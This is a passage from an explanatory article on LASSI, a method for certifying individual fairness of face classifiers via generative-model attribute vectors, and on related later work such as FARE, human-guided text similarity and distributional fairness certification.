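Peychev and colleagues found that LASSI raised both accuracy and certified fairness on the task of predicting whether someone wears earrings. That is encouraging, but about four in five people in CelebA don't wear them, so a classifier that always answered "no" would be right about 80% of the time and perfectly fair. Balanced accuracy, which revealed LCIFR's failure on German Credit, would be more informative than accuracy here.

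So far the producer knew what the consumer wanted to predict, but a separate producer is more useful if one representation can serve consumers with different aims. For this case, Peychev and colleagues used the reconstruction loss and tested the representation on seven CelebA tasks. Certified fairness remained high on tasks that had played no part in training R. Normalization has its clearest advantage over the contrastive loss here, because the contrastive loss would have arranged the faces by the label of a single task. The producer also has the least control over accuracy in this setting, since it can't know which details of a face a future consumer will need.

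CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, who are not representative of the general population. Peychev and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment on FairFace, a dataset balanced by race, this time predicting age group. LASSI again certified far more photographs than ordinary training did. SRI Lab's scripts show that the experiment needed its own Glow model and attribute vector, so a regulator who had approved a definition of similar faces for CelebA would have to approve a new one for FairFace. The result supports the training method more than any particular definition of similarity.

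Certified fairness for pale skin fell from 98.0% to 70.6% with larger images of 128 by 128 pixels. The latent code at that size has 49,152 numbers, four times as many as before, so a change in skin tone has more ways to affect the representation. The adversarial weight mattered a lot on the smaller images, so increasing it might recover part of the difference, but it is hard to tell how much. Even 128 by 128 is small for a photograph, and Glow takes more computation to train as the images grow.

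## What the certificates leave open, and the work since 2022

A certificate from LASSI covers faces that Glow generates, which may differ from the faces of real people. If Glow's paler version of a woman also has a narrower nose, the certificate covers a different woman, and the real woman's face with paler skin may not be on the segment. Peychev and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee depends on the generative model.

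### Generated images and real ones

This is hard to check on faces because nobody has photographs of the same person with several natural skin tones. Peychev and colleagues therefore used 3D Shapes, a dataset of computer-rendered scenes, with orientation as the sensitive attribute. The dataset shows every scene in 15 orientations, so they could compare the certificates with the true similar images. They trained the models on a biased training set, certified 300 test images in the usual way, and then ran the classifiers on the true renderings.

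The Naive model received no certificates, and 69.3% of the images changed class in at least one true orientation. LASSI certified 81.3% of the images, and only one of the 300 (0.3%) changed class. That image had no certificate, so all of the roughly 244 certified images kept their class in every true orientation. With no failures in that many cases, the underlying failure rate for certified images is probably below about 1.2%.

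This is good evidence that a certificate about generated images can carry over to real ones. But orientation in 3D Shapes is an easy attribute to learn. A renderer can change it without changing anything else, and the scenes have no hair, make-up or uneven lighting. Glow could do well here and still generate inaccurate images of how a person would look with darker skin. Computer-rendered heads would be a closer test, because an artist can change only their skin tone.

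Peychev and colleagues expected better normalizing flows to strengthen the certificates, and flows have improved a lot since 2022. TarFlow, which Apple researchers released in December 2024, is a flow built from transformers that generates images about as good as those from diffusion models. STARFlow extended this to higher resolutions in 2025. Nobody appears to have published a version of LASSI that uses either model, so the prediction remains untested.

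TarFlow looks like the better candidate. It turns images into codes quickly but is slow in the other direction, which the 2022 version of LASSI doesn't need. STARFlow runs inside the latent space of a separate autoencoder, which reproduces a photograph only approximately, so a certificate might again cover the neighbours of a slightly different face. For both models, someone would also have to check that moving along a straight line in latent space still changes skin tone smoothly, since more realistic images don't guarantee this.

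### What else the pale-skin vector changes

Even with a perfect generator, the attribute vector can change more than skin tone. It is the difference between two averages, so it includes everything that differs on average between celebrities with and without the pale-skin label. If those with the label more often have blond hair, a step along the vector also makes the hair a little blonder. If they smile less often, the step also weakens the smile, so a change in a smile classifier's output may be correct.

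Peychev and colleagues compared their vector with three alternatives. Denton and colleagues train a linear classifier to separate the two groups of codes and move perpendicular to its boundary. Ramaswamy and colleagues start from a similar boundary but also remove the part of the direction that would change the label the classifier is meant to predict. Li and Xu search for directions to which a given classifier is especially sensitive, but their method has no result for pale skin.

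The Naive model's certified fairness for pale skin depends heavily on the choice of vector. It is 0.6% with the difference of averages, 34.0% with the vector of Denton and colleagues, and 89.0% with that of Ramaswamy and colleagues. With the last vector, LASSI's training could add at most 11 percentage points, compared with the 97 it gained in the main experiment. Most of the main result therefore depends on one definition of similar faces.

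The percentages don't show whether the third vector isolates skin tone best. A high score may mean that a vector isolates skin tone or that it hardly alters the face, and a vector that changed nothing would score 100%. Telling these cases apart requires looking at the decoded images. The vector of Ramaswamy and colleagues also has a built-in advantage, because its construction leaves out the changes a smile classifier would react to. It therefore depends on the task, and a regulator who adopted it would need a separate vector for smiles, earrings and every other label. That is awkward when the producer doesn't know what the consumer will predict.

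A producer who can choose the vector after seeing the results can also choose the score, so the regulator should fix it beforehand.

### Equal treatment without a proof

The two models differ less in behaviour than in certified fairness. The Naive model gives the same class at both ends of the pale-skin segment for 78.4% of photographs, and LASSI does so for 99.6%. Together with the certified percentages, these figures split the test photographs roughly as follows.

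| Model | Class differs between the ends | Certified | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 21.6% | 0.6% | 77.8% |
| LASSI | 0.4% | 98.0% | 1.6% |

For more than three quarters of the photographs, the Naive model may well treat every skin tone alike, but the algorithm can't prove it. LASSI still improves behaviour substantially, by about 21 percentage points, cutting the share of photographs with a visible difference in treatment from more than one in five to one in 250. The rest of the 97-point gain is assurance that the model treats skin tones alike, which is valuable to an auditor who can't test every tone between the two extremes.

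The certificates rarely failed. The check of 150 model runs covered 46,800 photographs in total and found eight failures. Even if the algorithm had certified only a tenth of the photographs, the failure rate would be about 0.17%, well below the 1.1% that the theorem allows.

### Individuals and groups

Some objections would remain even if Glow and the vector were perfect. Peychev and colleagues cite an argument by the philosopher Will Fleisher (2021) that treating similar people alike is not always enough for fairness, and that a similarity rule may encode human biases. Their experiments show how many judgments go into such a rule. They avoided gender as a sensitive attribute, but in the FairFace experiment they used the race label "Black". A vector for this label is harder to defend than one for pale skin, because it represents race as something a face can have more or less of and includes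 whatever else differed between the two sets of photographs.

Individual fairness also doesn't imply group fairness. *Algorithmic Fairness in Education* (2020) gives the example of predicting which students will drop out. If male and female students drop out at different rates, individually fair predictions will differ on average between the two groups. The same can happen with faces. Suppose 60% of the pale people in a collection are smiling and 45% of the others are. A classifier that recognises every smile and ignores skin tone is fair to each individual, but its positive rates for the two groups differ by 15 percentage points.

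Dwork and colleagues worked out when individual and group fairness coincide. Their condition uses the earthmover distance, which is the smallest average distance that members of one group would have to move for the group to match the other. If this distance is small under the similarity metric, individual fairness keeps the groups' average outcomes close together. In LASSI's terms, suppose that moving every pale face one step back along the attribute vector produced exactly the same mix of faces as the other group. A classifier that gave every face and its shifted version the same class would then have equal positive rates for both groups. But the shift is only guaranteed to match the groups' averages, so their mixes of faces may still differ. For when the condition fails, Dwork and colleagues describe ways to force equal rates while preserving as much individual fairness as possible, which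 they call fair affirmative action.

Researchers at ETH Zurich, including two who worked on LASSI, addressed group fairness separately in *FARE* (Jovanović, Balunović et al., 2022). *FARE* bounds the gap in positive rates between groups for any classifier that a consumer might train on a representation. LASSI offers no such protection, because its consumer has to take part in the certification and one who wants to discriminate can skip it.

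FARE gets its guarantee by restricting the encoder. A decision tree sorts everyone into k cells, and all people in a cell receive the same representation. If p₀(i) and p₁(i) are the shares of the two groups that fall into cell i, then every possible classifier satisfies

gap ≤ ½ Σ |p₀(i) − p₁(i)|,

where the sum runs over all cells. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one group is spread over three cells in shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the other in shares of 30%, 30% and 40%. The bound is 20 percentage points. A consumer who wanted to discriminate as much as possible would approve only the first cell, and the gap would be exactly 20 points.

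The producer can only estimate the shares from a sample, so Jovanović and colleagues add safety margins that make the bound hold with 95% confidence. On Health, a dataset of insurance claims with age as the sensitive attribute, one classifier was 79.3% accurate and had a measured gap of 26.2%, compared with a proven bound of 39.1%. They then trained 24 other classifiers on the same representation, half of them to be as unfair as possible, and every classifier's gap stayed below the bound.

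A bound of 39.1% still permits substantial discrimination. The bound also gets looser when a representation is used for tasks it wasn't trained for. In one such test, a classifier with a measured gap of at most 20% had a bound of 73%. FARE also guarantees little for individuals, because two nearly identical people can fall on opposite sides of a split in the tree. The experiments use tabular data, where a split such as "older than 24" makes sense. A split on the brightness of one pixel would mean very little, so the tree would need better features to work on photographs.

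### Asking people who is similar

LASSI's regulator can define similarity without asking people whether the definition matches their intuitions. Dorner, Peychev and colleagues (2022) did ask people about similarity, but for text rather than images, in *Human-Guided Fair Classification for Natural Language Processing*. They note that certified methods, including LASSI, need a known similarity metric of a specific form, which isn't always available.

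The task was to recognise toxic online comments. The usual approach replaces words for one demographic group with words for another and requires the classifier to give both versions the same label. But sometimes the two versions should get different labels. For example, calling a film old is harmless, but replacing "old" with "gay" turns the comment into an insult. Dorner and colleagues generated a more varied set of 100,000 candidate pairs using word replacement, the language model GPT-3, and a style-transfer model that rewrites mentions of a group.

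Dorner and colleagues showed 720 pairs to crowdworkers, with nine people judging each pair. In 83% to 86% of individual answers, depending on how the pair was made, workers judged that different treatment would be unfair. The majority judged it unfair for 94% to 98% of pairs. So most of the automatically generated pairs were reasonable, but the majority vote hides quite a lot of disagreement. In a later round, the researchers collected two more opinions on each of 500 uncertain pairs that one worker had marked as deserving similar treatment. The majority disagreed with that worker in 47% of cases.

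Learning the similarity rule from these judgments was harder. With 5,490 labelled pairs, the best model reached a balanced accuracy of 66.7%, where guessing gives 50%. A toxicity classifier trained on all the generated pairs treated 96.5% of human-approved pairs alike, up from 82.1% without this training, but its balanced accuracy fell from 88.2% to 85.9%. Filtering the generated pairs with the learned rule first did not clearly improve the results further, probably because most of the pairs were already suitable.

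These percentages measure behaviour on a finite list of pairs, so they prove nothing about other comments. Dorner and colleagues also warn against using the labels directly in high-stakes settings, because most of the workers were in the United States and they were neither experts in discrimination law nor the people affected. The crowdsourcing step would still be easy to apply to LASSI. People could look at decoded faces from both ends of a segment and say whether they see the same person with a different skin tone. This would directly test the competing pale-skin vectors and be far cheaper than training a new generator.

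### Beyond the test photographs

LASSI's 98.0% was measured on a particular set of test photographs. Each new applicant needs a separate certificate, and the percentage may change if the population does. *Certification of Distributional Individual Fairness* (2023) addresses this with a guarantee for whole populations. For every population within a chosen earthmover distance of the original, it bounds how much the classifier's output can differ, on average, between similar individuals. The bound therefore covers likely inputs without having to cover every conceivable one.

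A distributional certificate bounds an average, so it can miss large changes for a few people. If a classifier changed its score by 0.5 for 2% of people and not at all for the rest, the average difference would be only 0.01. LASSI's certificate is more useful to a single applicant, and the distributional one to a regulator who oversees a system for years.

Zhang and Sun (2025), in *Correct-By-Construction*, aim for a guarantee that covers every possible input. They call Peychev and colleagues' guarantee local because it covers the inputs around one given person. Existing tools for checking the whole input space rarely succeed on trained networks. One such verifier proved none of 25 commonly used classifiers fair, finding 19 unfair and leaving six undecided. Zhang and Sun therefore start with an untrained network, which is easy to verify because it gives almost everyone the same answer, and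 try to keep it fair during training. They do this by randomly replacing the sensitive attribute with another value, at a rate chosen so that the updates don't favour any group on average.

In nine combinations of dataset and sensitive attribute, changing the attribute never changed the trained network's prediction for anyone in the test set. With LCIFR, LASSI's predecessor, this was true for only 51.1% of people in a law school dataset. With the distributional method, it was true for 90.4% of people in that dataset and 100% of the criminal defendants in the Compas dataset. But the distributional method's accuracy on Compas was 55.4%, about the same as the untrained network's, so it had probably stopped distinguishing between defendants. Zhang and Sun's method lost less accuracy, with 67.8% compared with 72.5% for ordinary training.

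Their central theorem shows only that an updated network is fair in expectation, and the argument relies on approximations that hold for small steps. Their claim that the trained network is guaranteed to be fair therefore doesn't follow. Running the verifier on the finished networks could have settled the matter, but they report its results for their own networks only before training.

The definition of similarity is also very narrow, since two people count as similar only if they differ in the sensitive column and nothing else. Any classifier that never receives this column is therefore fair under this definition for every input, without special training. *Algorithmic Fairness in Education* calls withholding the column "fairness through unawareness", and its weakness is that the remaining columns can still reveal the attribute. A photograph has no such column, so the method, whose six datasets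 are all tables, has no obvious counterpart for LASSI's problem.

### Learning the metric

In *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models* (May 2026), Olson, Deng and colleagues still describe the difficulty of learning a similarity metric as a barrier to using individual fairness in practice. They ask people questions of the form "is person i more similar to j or to k?" and use the answers to learn a Mahalanobis distance, which gives each feature and each pair of features its own weight. They prove that their algorithm converges quickly to the true metric. In their experiments, a classifier that was fair under the learned metric was about as fair under the true one.

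People can answer comparisons like these more easily than a request for a number, and they could make them about faces. But a full Mahalanobis distance on Glow's 12,288-dimensional codes would have about 75 million separate weights, far too many to learn from human answers. A regulator would first have to narrow the choice, for example to a few candidate attribute vectors.

The convergence proof also assumes that a true metric exists. *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) disputes this. It describes the similarity of two people as an essentially contested construct, meaning that people understand it differently in different contexts, and argues that any practical measure will probably miss part of what they mean. It criticises Dwork and colleagues for writing of a metric "as agreed upon by society", because the phrase hides assumptions that someone would have to state and test. More answers from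 crowdworkers can reduce the noise in a learned metric, but if the respondents disagree about what similarity means, the metric will be a compromise that some of them would reject.
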